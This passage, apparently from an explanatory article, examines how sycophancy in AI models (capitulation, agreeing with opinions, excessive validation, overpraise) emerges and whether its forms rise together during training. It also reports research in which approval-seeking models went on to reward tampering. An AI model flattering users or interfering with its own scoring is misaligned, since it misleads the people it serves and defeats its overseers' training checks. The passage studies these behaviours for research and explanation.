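The instructions also asked for answers that validated the user's feelings, and too much validation is itself social sycophancy. The models may therefore have learned some of their sycophancy directly, rather than through one form spreading to another.

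### Does one form bring the others with it?

Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to seek approval could go on to seek reward more strategically. They studied the progression from flattery to reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the process that scores it. According to Ye and colleagues, standard training against harmful behaviour did not reliably prevent reward tampering. The models had apparently learned something more general than a habit of flattery. But the researchers had deliberately trained them to seek approval, so the experiment doesn't show what usually happens in an ordinary assistant.

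Less is known about whether a remedy for one sycophantic behaviour also reduces the others. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic data generated for the purpose. They studied agreement with users' claims and opinions, so their result doesn't show whether such training also reduces unwarranted praise.

The table shows little sign that the forms of sycophancy rise and fall together in ordinary models. During Tülu 3's preference training, agreement with opinions rose by 7.2 points while capitulation fell by 5.8 and social sycophancy hardly changed. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its last stage of training, by 11.7 points, while its social sycophancy fell slightly. That stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't depend on pleasing anyone.

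None of the three tests measures praise for a user's work, so they can't show when an assistant learned to overpraise poems. The closest evidence is still the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. In it, reinforcement learning made Claude 2's feedback depend more on what the user liked but hardly changed how often the model adopted users' answers.

Even a single form of sycophancy can develop differently in models with the same starting point. Huang and Cai compared assistants that different developers had made from the same base model, and found that they gave in to pressure on different questions. They also tried to predict which questions Tülu 3 8B would give in on. Results from its own preference-training stage removed 85 per cent of the error left after accounting for its behaviour without pressure, while results from another assistant with the same base removed only 19 per cent.

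Gupta and colleagues similarly found that post-training made models more responsive to all kinds of misleading cue, but that the internal directions for different cues were often distinct. In Llama, the direction for adopting a user's suggested answer pointed partly away from the one for sticking to an invented earlier reply attributed to the model. This is not so surprising, because the first cue gets the model to defer to the user and the second gets it to stand by what it seems to have said.

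### One pressure, several habits

A single training pressure could still cause many of these differences. If raters reward whatever pleases the user, a model might learn to give in, to praise and to reassure as three separate habits, each from the conversations in which it was rewarded.

RLHF need not make separate habits equally common, because the result depends on how often the model showed each habit beforehand. Suppose the fine-tuned model overpraises 40 per cent of poems, because it imitated enthusiastic sample answers, but gives way over only 1 per cent of correct sums. Raters choose the overpraise 55 per cent of the time and the capitulation 60 per cent of the time. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the worked example, RLHF would raise overpraise to about 83 per cent and capitulation to about 37 per cent. The assistant would still overpraise far more often than it gave way, even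 though raters preferred capitulation more strongly.
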